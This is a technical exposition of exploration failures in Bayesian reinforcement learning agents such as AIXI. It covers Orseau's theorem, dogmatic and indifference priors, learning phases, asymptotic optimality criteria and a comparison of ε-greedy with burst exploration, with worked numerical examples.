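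The proof begins with a deterministic environment $\mu$ in which exploring is useless. The agent starts in a home state with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent at home. If the agent chooses "explore" at step $t$, it enters a corridor where it gets no reward for $H_t(1/t)$ steps, whatever it does, and then returns home. By then, at most a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight that remained at step $t$ is left. Staying forever is the best policy, with a value of 1/2.

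Suppose that the Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it chose to explore at time $t$, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. These values shrink towards zero, so by on-policy convergence the agent's own estimates of them would also have to shrink towards zero.

But the estimate can't become that small, because the agent could always plan to stay at home. That plan is worth 1/2 in $\mu$ and at least 0 in every other environment. Since $\mu$ is deterministic, it gives every percept the agent receives probability 1, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore values its best plan at $w(\mu)/2$ or more. This contradicts the previous paragraph, so the agent explores only finitely often and always stays at home after some step $t_0$.

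For example, let $w(\mu)$ be 0.01. The agent then always values its best plan at 0.005 or more. If it explores at step 1,000, its policy is really worth at most 0.001, so it overestimates that value by at least 0.004. It can make errors this large only finitely many times, and it stops exploring because its estimates of its own policy's value become more accurate.

Now suppose a second environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ until $t_0$, but from then on the action "explore" gives reward 1 every time. The agent sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it makes the same choices. It stays at home and gets 1/2 per step, while exploring would get it 1. The environment $\nu$ is computable, because a program for it needs only the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$, which exists even if nobody can calculate it from the prior. So $\nu$ has had positive weight from the start. That weight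 doesn't help, because the agent never explores after $t_0$, and only exploring would distinguish $\nu$ from $\mu$.

Orseau's name for this is the "good enough effect", as Leike reports, because the agent settles for a strategy that seems good enough.

A forecaster would notice such a change, because it sees the new symbols whether or not it predicted them. Suppose a 40-bit program generates a sequence that follows one rule until step $t_0$ and another rule afterwards. The Bayesian forecaster makes at most 40 mistakes in total, however late the change comes. In $\nu$, the change affects only what happens after an action that the agent no longer takes, so the agent can predict every percept correctly from $t_0$ on and still earn half of the reward it could.

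The theorem needs few conditions. The discount function must be computable, because the length of the corridor depends on it and $\mu$ would otherwise fall outside the class. The agent must also be uncertain about enough environments, though the proof uses only $\mu$ and the environments that diverge from it at some later step. The theorem's conclusion can fail if the class is restricted. For example, Hutter proved that in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, the Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit.

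In the full class, a growing horizon does not protect the agent. The agent with the discount $\gamma_t=1/t^2$ kept testing for the switch forever because each test lost it only one step's reward. The corridor, however, gets longer as the agent's horizon grows. Exploring at step 1,000 means 66 steps without reward at a fixed discount of 0.9, and roughly a million with $\gamma_t=1/t^2$. In both cases, those steps carry at least 99.9% of the weight that the agent still assigns to the future.

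This agent has calculated correctly, like the agents that gave up on a lever. Orseau's journal version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), calls this behaviour "still the most rational one". A different exploration rule could do better in $\nu$, but it would lose reward in $\mu$ every time it entered the corridor.

How soon the agent stops exploring depends on the prior. If $\mu$ has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent's estimate has a floor of only about one two-millionth, so the proof allows frequent exploration during the first two million steps. The theorem also allows the agent to stop early. Under a dogmatic prior, which heavily weights environments that punish any departure from one given policy, the agent may never explore at all.

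## How can a bad prior fix an agent's behaviour forever?

A prior can make the agent believe that any departure from one particular policy will probably end all its future reward. The agent then has a reason never to depart, and while it follows the policy, it observes nothing that could change this belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a prior can contain such a belief and still give positive weight to every computable environment. The paper calls this a dogmatic prior, because it can make the agent stick to any computable policy, or "ideology".

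### Building the prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a computable deterministic policy $\pi$, and a small positive number $\varepsilon$. The policy can be as bad as you like. For example, the lecture slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015) use a lazy policy that does nothing at every step.

Next comes an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first departure on, it pays a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. A program for $\nu$ needs only the programs for $\xi$ and $\pi$, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. (This relies on the slight enlargement of the class, because $\xi$ itself isn't computable. Leike later gave a version of the proof for classes that don't contain the mixture, in which every environment gets its own punishing twin.)

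The dogmatic mixture combines the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight in $\xi'$, so the new mixture is still universal. Its two coefficients sum to less than 1, which the theory allows. Dividing each by their sum gives $\nu$ a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a share of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

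Obedience never changes these shares. If the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$, then $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives $\nu$ the posterior weight

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent's belief in punishment starts at $1/1.1\approx0.909$ and is still 0.909 after a million obedient steps. The agent learns about its surroundings during those steps, but $\nu$ copies the predictions of $\xi$, so both components improve equally and their relative weights stay the same.

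Now compare the agent's options after such a history. If it keeps following $\pi$, it expects the same reward under both components, so obedience is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. If it takes some other action, it gets 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so the departure is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

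Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, $\pi$'s action is therefore the only optimal one. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most about 0.091. An agent that expects 0.11 from doing nothing will do nothing, even if under $\xi$ another action would certainly bring a reward of 1 at every step.

### A little suspicion is often enough

A belief in hell much weaker than 91% can be enough to stop the agent from exploring. In the example with environments A and B and a discount of 0.9, the best plan began with the right lever and was worth 0.539. Suppose that A and B each have a twin in which the first pull of the right lever ends all reward, and that the twins have a combined weight of $p$. The same plan is now worth $(1-p)\times0.539$, while pulling left is still worth 0.5, so the agent won't test the right lever if $p$ exceeds about 0.07.

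Patience hardly helps once the twins are included, although without them a discount of 0.999 cut the risk of permanently abandoning the better lever to 1/256. At any discount, the right lever can't be worth more than 0.59 outside hell, which is what the agent would average if it knew the truth from the start. So no discount makes the test worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 0.15. A more patient agent gives more weight to what it could learn, but also to an eternity without reward.

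Aslanides reproduced the effect in software. The agent stood in the corner of a grid and believed that the neighbouring squares were very probably traps, which would give it −5 per step forever. Waiting there gave it −1 per step. The grid contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never collected a positive reward.

### How long does obedience last?

The theorem's condition concerns the agent's own estimate of $\pi$'s value, which could fall below $\varepsilon$ while the agent is still learning. The bound from Orseau's proof rules this out in many cases. In a deterministic environment $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$ in $\xi$, the estimate is always at least $w(\mu)$ times the true value of $\pi$. If $\mu$ has weight $2^{-20}$ and $\pi$ is always worth at least 1/2 there, the estimate never falls below $2^{-21}$, so a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=2^{-22}$ keeps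 the agent following $\pi$ forever. The same is true in every other deterministic environment that has at least that weight and in which $\pi$ is always worth at least 1/2.

If $\mu$ is random, its weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value. So if $\varepsilon$ is a hundred times smaller, the agent obeys forever with a probability of at least 99%.

Obedience can end when the expected value of following $\pi$ falls below $\varepsilon$. If obedience is worth 0.05 and some other action has value 0.9 under $\xi$, departing is worth about $0.091\times0.9\approx0.082$, so the agent departs. A single positive reward after that refutes $\nu$ completely and leaves the agent with the ordinary mixture $\xi$, but the belief in hell gives the agent good reason to avoid the action that could refute it. Someone who controls the rewards could try to make the agent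 depart by giving it no reward for obedience. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the longer this takes, because the agent must come to expect almost no further reward from $\pi$.

### What the agent can be made to do

As a corollary of the theorem, for any computable policy $\pi$ and any margin, some universal prior brings AIXI's value, measured from the first step, within that margin of $\pi$'s value in every environment, including those where $\pi$ earns nothing. The proof uses the effective horizon. With a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, what AIXI does after the first 44 steps changes its value by less than 0.01. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and so finitely many histories of that length, and $\pi$ has some positive estimated value after each of them. A dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values makes AIXI copy $\pi$ for all 44 steps.

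If the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning it gives no weight to rewards after some step $m$, the same reasoning applies to its whole life. For any deterministic policy, computable or not, there is then a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

Leike and Hutter also apply the theorem to simpler tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward. In sequence prediction with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns 1/3 on average, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. Even if the agent sees each bit after guessing and can forecast the next one perfectly, it answers wrongly two times out of three, because it expects to lose all future reward if it answers correctly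 when the policy calls for a wrong answer.

An agent that cares only about its next reward would not get stuck in this last example. Whenever $\pi$ calls for a wrong guess, the agent expects almost no reward from following it, so it has almost nothing to lose by deviating. Leike and Hutter call this agent so "hedonistic" that no threat of hell can deter it. Restricting the class of environments can also protect the agent. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can't be punished forever, and Hutter's optimality result for that class holds for any positive prior weights, provided the horizon grows.

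### Priors that make every action look the same

A dogmatic prior singles out one policy. The indifference prior, from the same paper, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The construction changes the universal machine on which the environment programs run. Every program for the new machine begins with a key of $m$ bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the key bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. If the bit is 0, it passes the action on unchanged. AIXI's prior treats all keys as equally likely, so whichever action the agent chooses, it expects the rest of the program to receive a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Learning one key bit doesn't help the agent predict the next, because each step has its own. The agent's actions therefore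 have no effect on the percepts it expects, so every policy is optimal according to its beliefs, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The trick works only up to step $m$. If the agent lives longer and keeps the same machine, its actions start to matter again. A forecaster using this machine has a similar problem. The usual guarantee limits a forecaster's mistakes to the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Every program here is at least $m$ bits long, so the forecaster could be wrong throughout the first $m$ steps without violating the guarantee.

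Leike's thesis adds a third construction for AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches for formal proofs that programs never overstate the value of their own policies, then follows the verified program with the highest value estimate. Leike changes the universal machine so that it would produce an impossibly high value if a search for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic succeeded. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the new machine behaves exactly like the old one. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and never takes an action. Leike calls this the Gödel prior.

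### How unusual are these priors?

Leike and Hutter measure the distance between such priors and reasonable ones by counting the extra bits needed to run one universal machine on another. In the table, $U$ is the ordinary machine and $K$ is the length of the shortest description on it. Both columns give upper bounds.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
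|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

By this measure the indifference prior is extreme, since for a lifetime of 1,000 steps it adds 1,000 bits to every ordinary program. The dogmatic prior is much closer to the ordinary one. The last column gives 4 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 20 bits for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. In the other direction, the number of bits is small if $\pi$ is simple, and "always do nothing" is among the simplest policies.

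A few bits hardly matter for pure prediction. When $\varepsilon=0.1$, every environment keeps at least 1/11 of its old weight, so the limit on a forecaster's mistakes over an infinite sequence rises by at most four. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for predictors trained to imitate a universal mixture. Changing the reference machine alters the error bound only by constants that depend on the two machines, not on the environment or the length of the sequence. Such results are called invariance theorems. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have none, because the same 4 bits can determine whether it ever tries a second action.

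*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that one can choose the universal machine so that the standard prior, $2^{-K}$, is itself dogmatic, with no special weights added by hand. The definition of AIXI leaves the choice of machine open, so an agent with this prior is still an AIXI agent.

Leike and Hutter prove only that such priors exist, not that an ordinary programming language would produce one. An informal argument suggests it might not. Replacing a 0 with a 1 in the program for $\nu$ gives a "heaven" that rewards any departure with 1 forever. The two programs have about the same length, so in a language without a special bias, the risk of hell and the chance of heaven should partly cancel out. This isn't a proof, because if the program for hell were just 4 bits shorter, hell would be sixteen times as likely as heaven.

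Orseau's theorem, by contrast, applies to every universal prior, so choosing a better one can't prevent the failure, though the agent may explore sensibly for a long time before it starts exploring too little. A dogmatic prior is a special choice that a better prior can avoid, but it can stop the agent from exploring at the first step, in every environment where $\pi$ looks good enough.

### Choosing a more natural machine

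Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but ruling out such machines requires a definition of a natural one, which is hard to give. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by treating machines as the states of a random process, in which one machine is more likely to simulate another if the program needed to do so is short. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists.

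Another option is to accept only machines that can run a chosen reference machine with a short program, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. Their table also suggests that the test would exclude an indifference prior for a long lifetime, yet might well admit a dogmatic prior with a simple policy and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a machine that stands out enough for everyone to choose it. The exact choice makes little difference if the programs that matter for the paper's proofs are short on that machine. This is a good answer for induction, where the machine affects only the constants. For an agent, we would still have to show that the agreed machine isn't dogmatic.

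### Teaching the agent first

Another proposal is to start with a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many different actions. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't depend on who chose an action, so the agent learns from forced actions as well as from its own. This works very well against the prior built above, because one forced departure followed by any positive reward rules out $\nu$ permanently. Leike makes the related point that Bayesian agents in general may not explore enough by themselves, but learn enough to act optimally when given a policy that does explore enough.

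But a learning phase has to end. Let $\nu_T$ be an environment that copies $\xi$ until step $T$, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from $\pi$ only from then on. If the operator ends the learning phase before step $T$, the phase provides no evidence against $\nu_T$, and the earlier proof applies unchanged to everything that follows. Describing $\nu_T$ takes only the extra bits needed to specify $T$, which are very few for a round number such as a million.

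A sensible operator also won't force the agent to try every action. If the prior leads the agent to expect a huge reward for burning down the laboratory, the operator won't test that expectation, and the agent will still hold it after training. A learning phase can correct only a moderately biased prior, and someone still has to make sure that the remaining bias is harmless.

### Adding exploration

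Leike and Hutter suggest changing the agent instead of the prior, by making it explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise names Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, as a way to repair AIXI. An agent that keeps departing from $\pi$ soon finds out whether hell is real. Unlike a learning phase, this exploration never has to end, so the agent also reaches the punishments that start at step $T$.

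But an exploring agent must act against its own judgment. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it departs from $\pi$ even though it assigns probability 0.909 to losing all future reward by doing so. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to BayesExp, an exploring agent designed by Tor Lattimore, which has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If $\nu$ is the true environment, the dogmatic agent is right to follow $\pi$, and the exploring agent loses all future reward the first time it departs from $\pi$.

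## Which standards of eventual optimality can any agent meet?

A dogmatic agent is perfect by its own beliefs, so a standard that can expose a bad prior has to refer to the true environment. The usual choice is to ask whether the agent's value eventually catches up with the best attainable value. At step $t$ the gap between them is

$$\delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class if this gap vanishes in every environment of the class. There are several versions of the standard because a random quantity can vanish in several senses.

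Both values start from the agent's actual history, so past losses don't count. Once an agent falls into a trap where all rewards are zero, its gap is zero, because the best policy can't earn anything there either. Lattimore and Hutter think this weakness is probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

### Strong, weak and in mean

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's time average, $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\delta_k$, go to zero with probability 1. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step $t$ to go to zero.

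The in-mean version is equivalent to requiring that, for every margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, because the gap lies between 0 and 1. If the expected gap is 0.0001, the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 1%. Conversely, the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Strong optimality implies both optimality in mean and weak optimality, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues show that weak optimality doesn't imply optimality in mean, using a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives 1. Suppose the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, each bad pull causes a gap of at least 0.1 at that step, so the gap keeps returning and the agent isn't optimal in mean.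 But each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps up to that point. The first 1,000 steps include ten bad pulls, so the average gap is about 0.01. After a million steps it is about 0.00002, and it keeps shrinking towards 0, so the agent is weakly optimal in this environment.

An agent can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose an agent decides at random at each step $2^n$ which arm to pull until step $2^{n+1}$, choosing the bad arm with probability $1/n$ and the good arm otherwise. From step $2^n$ on, the probability of a bad pull is never more than $1/n$, so the expected gap goes to zero and the agent is optimal in mean. However, the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ diverges and the decisions are independent, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. By the end of each bad block, the gap has been close to 1 for about half of the steps so far.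 The average gap therefore keeps returning to about 1/2, so the agent isn't weakly optimal.

Some agents only get within a fixed distance of the best value. Kim and Lee call a policy strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if, with probability 1, the gap is eventually at most $\varepsilon$ plus an amount that shrinks to zero. Their agent AIQI meets this standard. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action if it keeps behaving as it does, without modelling the environment. It also acts at random at a fixed rate, which is why the gap needn't vanish. For a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their theorem requires AIQI to act at random on at most one step in 1,000. The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future reward.

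### Where the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds

The most demanding criterion is self-optimisation. A self-optimising policy's gap vanishes even if another policy chose all the past actions, so the policy can't rely on having explored. In contrast to Orseau's theorem, Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that if any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

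The theorem allows a different comparison policy $\pi_t$ for each step $t$, which takes over at that step. It requires the gap of $\pi_t$ at step $t$ to go to zero in every environment of the class, on the histories that the true environment and the acting policy produce. It isn't enough for each $\pi_t$ to do well on a history it produced itself. Leike reports that this condition has caused great confusion, because a later statement of the theorem doesn't make clear which histories it refers to.

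The proof is short. Write $\pi_\xi$ for the Bayes-optimal policy, and evaluate everything after the same history $h$:

$$w(\mu\mid h)\,(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu).$$

The first inequality holds because every term of the sum is at least zero and $\mu$ contributes one of them. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest average value under the agent's current weights, and so the smallest average gap. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption, and the weight of $\mu$ stays bounded away from zero with probability 1, so the gap of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ also goes to zero. For example, if $\mu$ keeps a weight of at least 0.01 and the average gap of $\pi_t$ has fallen to 0.0001, then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in $\mu$ is within 0.01 of the best value.

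Together with Orseau's theorem, this implies that no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments.

The two-lever example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the agent has always pulled the left lever, so it still can't tell environment A from B. With a discount of 0.9, pulling right loses at least 0.03 of value in B, and pulling left loses at least 0.03 in A, no matter how many steps have passed. Even a policy that tosses a coin has a gap of at least 0.015 in one of the two environments.

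The loss disappears if the horizon grows. With $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, at step one million the next 1,000 steps carry about 0.1% of the remaining weight. A policy can therefore ignore its history, test the right lever 1,000 times, and then keep to the better lever, losing less than 0.001.

Hutter's result for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states uses the same idea. The proof only requires that some policy visits every state infinitely often. The comparison policy $\pi_t$ ignores the history, acts at random for a while, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the best policy according to those estimates. The random phase grows without limit but becomes a vanishing share of the horizon if $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ goes to 1. The weights $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting doesn't. So the Bayes-optimal agent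 is self-optimising if the class is a countable set of such processes and the discount meets this condition.

Hutter also considers an agent that has a known lifetime of $m$ steps and weights all rewards equally. If the agent acts randomly for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, it spends a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of its lifetime exploring, and its remaining estimation errors are of the same order. In a lifetime of a million steps, it would explore for 10,000 steps, or 1% of the total.

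The growing horizon is essential. A choice between levers is a Markov decision process with a single state, so it is ergodic, but the Bayes-optimal agent with a discount of 0.5 never tried the right lever.

An agent can't use the theorem in the full class by exploring until the Bayes-optimal policy's value is close to the best attainable and then switching to that policy. Leike points out that the agent would have to know $\mu$ to tell when to switch. Kim and Lee show that AIQI isn't self-optimising either. If another policy generated the history, AIQI learns how much reward each action brings when that policy continues, which may differ from the reward AIQI would get if it took over.

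### A reward behind a long run of bad actions

Lattimore and Hutter proved three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so it doesn't randomise.

The first result is that no such policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose one were, and put it in an environment $\mu$ where the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. The best policy always goes up and has value 1/2. Call it a long test if the agent goes down $H_t(3/4)$ times in a row, starting at some step $t$. That is just long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight: 3 steps for a discount of 0.9, and 29 steps for 0.99. (Lattimore and Hutter index the horizon by the share of weight used up and count one step fewer, so they write $H_t(1/4)$.)

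At the start of a long test, the agent's value is at most $\frac34\times\frac12=\frac38$, so the gap is at least 1/8. A strongly optimal agent can have a gap that large only finitely often, so there is a time $T$ after which it never begins another long test.

Let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ until $T$. After that, up pays 1/2 and down pays 0 until the agent carries out a long test. From the last step of that test on, down always pays 1. The agent never completes such a test, so it sees the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and its value is at most 1/2. Going down forever is worth more than 3/4, because the steps before the reward begins carry less than a quarter of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, going down forever gives rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, for a value of 0.81. The agent's value is therefore more than 1/4 below the optimum at every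 step from $T$ on. This also rules out the $\varepsilon$-version for deterministic policies whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4, as Kim and Lee note.

Orseau's theorem concerns Bayes-optimal agents, whereas this proof covers every deterministic policy. But the proof depends on the time $T$, which may not exist for a randomised policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, explain that a randomised agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

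In $\mu$, with a discount of 0.9, that rate would produce infinitely many single downs but only finitely many long tests, because three downs in a row have a probability of about $1/t^3$ and these probabilities have a finite sum. A slower decline works, such as going down with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently at each step. At step one million this probability is 1%, and the gap is at most half that. A long test begins at step $t$ with probability about $1/t$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum. With probability 1, the agent therefore runs infinitely many long tests, while its gap in $\mu$ goes to zero. The agent will find the reward in $\nu$ whatever $T$ is.

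The agent has to decide again each time, because if it tossed a coin once and then committed to the whole test, its value would drop by at least 1/8 whenever a test began, which would happen infinitely often.

According to Lattimore and Hutter, strong optimality essentially requires an agent to stop exploring. For a randomised agent, only the probability of exploring has to go to zero, so Leike stresses that their theorem holds only for deterministic policies.

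### An environment that inverts a policy

The second impossibility result is that, for every discount function, no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard in every computable environment. For any such policy, there is an environment that gives reward 1 when the agent's action differs from the one the policy prescribes and 0 when it matches. This environment is computable because a program can run the policy on the history and compare the actions. The policy always receives 0 there, although an agent that always chose a different action would always receive 1, so the policy's gap is 1 at every step.

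A weakly optimal deterministic policy must therefore be incomputable. The argument doesn't apply to incomputable policies such as AIXI, because the environment that inverts them is also incomputable and so falls outside the class.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a random number generator could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. A small change to the construction suggests they were right. Suppose the program makes a fresh random choice at each step, with probabilities that can be calculated from the history. An environment can then estimate those probabilities to within 0.01 and give a reward of 1 for whichever action has the lower estimate. The program receives an average reward of at most about 0.51 per step, when 1 is possible.

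How much this matters depends on the environment. The inverting environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and Lattimore and Hutter argue that the real world is generally not so adversarial, though another learning agent might be. A smaller class of environments can also exclude such adversarial ones. If a program can list the class, a computer with a source of random numbers can run their exploring agent. This is true of finite Markov decision processes with rational rewards and deterministic transitions.

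### Agents that look too far ahead

The third result is that under some discount functions, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. Lattimore and Hutter use the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, for which $\Gamma_t=1/t$. After $k$ more steps, a fraction $t/(t+k)$ of this weight is left, so half of it lies in the next $t$ steps and $H_t(1/2)=t$, which means the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

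In the environment $\mu$, up now gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose the agent infinitely often starts a test at some step $t$ and goes down for the next $t$ steps. Throughout the first half of the test, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls on steps where the agent loses 1/4, so the gap is at least 1/16. These steps make up about a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap at the end of the test is at least about 1/64. Since this happens infinitely often, the average can't go to zero.

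So a weakly optimal agent makes only finitely many of these tests. Again, let $\nu$ be identical to $\mu$ until the last one is over, and let down pay 1 forever once the agent has completed another. The agent never does, and its value stays at 1/2 or below. Going down forever pays 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the other half, which gives

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac58 .$$

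The gap is at least 1/8 from then on, and so is the limit of its average.

With geometric discounting, each test has a fixed length, so an agent can space its tests further and further apart until they take up a negligible share of its time. Here each test lasts as long as the agent's whole life before it, so each one pushes the average gap back up, however rare the tests are.

Leike gives a more general version, due to Lattimore, in which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if, for some $\varepsilon$, the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ doesn't become negligible compared with $t$. This result covers the weights $1/t^2$, which make the Bayes-optimal agent self-optimising in ergodic Markov decision processes. A growing horizon helps there because every environment in the class can be explored in a limited time, but in the full class the length of the necessary test can grow with the horizon.

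The horizon grows more slowly with the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which Leike and colleagues use as an example. These weights satisfy Hutter's condition and avoid this impossibility result. At step 10,000, 99% of the remaining weight lies within about 940 steps, compared with 990,000 steps for $1/t^2$.

This proof doesn't extend to randomised policies either. Suppose the agent starts going down at every step $2^n$ and stops with probability $(\ln n)/2^n$ before each further step. It continues for $2^n$ steps with probability about $1/n$, so it completes infinitely many tests. Yet at every point in a test, it expects to continue for at most $2^n/\ln n$ steps, a share of its horizon that shrinks to zero, and its gap in $\mu$ shrinks too. This example doesn't show that some randomised policy is weakly optimal in the whole class.

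### Which agents meet which standard

Several agents meet one of these standards, either in all computable environments or only in the deterministic ones. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores in random bursts, and BayesExp explores when it expects to learn enough. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under any discount function. Leike and colleagues leave open whether it is also weakly optimal, but Cohen and colleagues later list it as weakly optimal. Inq, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper, randomises at every step and is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded.

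| Criterion | Environments | Discounting | Attainable? | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-optimising | Countable class of ergodic finite Markov decision processes | $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t\to1$ | Yes | Bayes-optimal agent |
| Self-optimising | All computable | Any computable | No | None |
| Strong | Deterministic computable | Any computable | Not by a deterministic policy | None |
| Strong | All computable | Bounded horizon | Yes, by randomising | Inq |
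| Strong, up to an error $\varepsilon$ | Any class for which the agent has a grain of truth | Geometric | Yes, by randomising | AIQI |
| In mean | Any countable class | Any | Yes | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | Deterministic computable | Geometric | Yes, but not by a computable policy | Burst-exploring agent |
| Weak | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than $t$ | Yes | BayesExp |
| Weak | Deterministic computable | Horizon grows in proportion to $t$ | Not by a deterministic policy | None |

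## Is exploring at random enough?

Making some of an agent's actions random is a simple way to keep it from giving up too early. At each step, an ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability, called its exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

Exploring at random works reasonably well in bandits. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an ε-greedy agent's total loss over $T$ pulls, compared with always pulling the best arm, is on the order of $T^{2/3}$, while better methods lose on the order of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10,000 rather than 1,000 over a million pulls. Cohen and colleagues note that ε-greedy exploration is also enough in Markov decision processes, but not in environments that keep entering completely new states. A chatbot, for example, never returns to an earlier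 state during a conversation.

### Long sequences

Even in a Markov decision process, random exploration can take a very long time to find a reward. The standard example is a "combination lock", where each attempt lasts $H$ steps and brings a reward only if every action is correct. The agent therefore has to guess the whole sequence at once, which takes on the order of $2^H$ attempts when there are two actions. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success for ten steps and about one in a trillion for forty. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) gives a similar bound for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. All its estimates stay at zero until the agent first gets the sequence right.

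A small guaranteed reward makes the problem worse. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" gives 0 until the agent has gone down ten times in a row, and 1 from then on. With a discount of 0.99, going down forever is worth about 0.9. An ε-greedy agent with an exploration rate of 10% prefers up, so it goes down with probability 0.05 at each step. On average, it takes about ten trillion steps to go down ten times in a row. If the agent instead starts a burst of ten random actions with probability 1% at each step, it explores for about the same share of the time, but each burst succeeds with probability 1/1,024. The average wait falls to about 110,000 steps.

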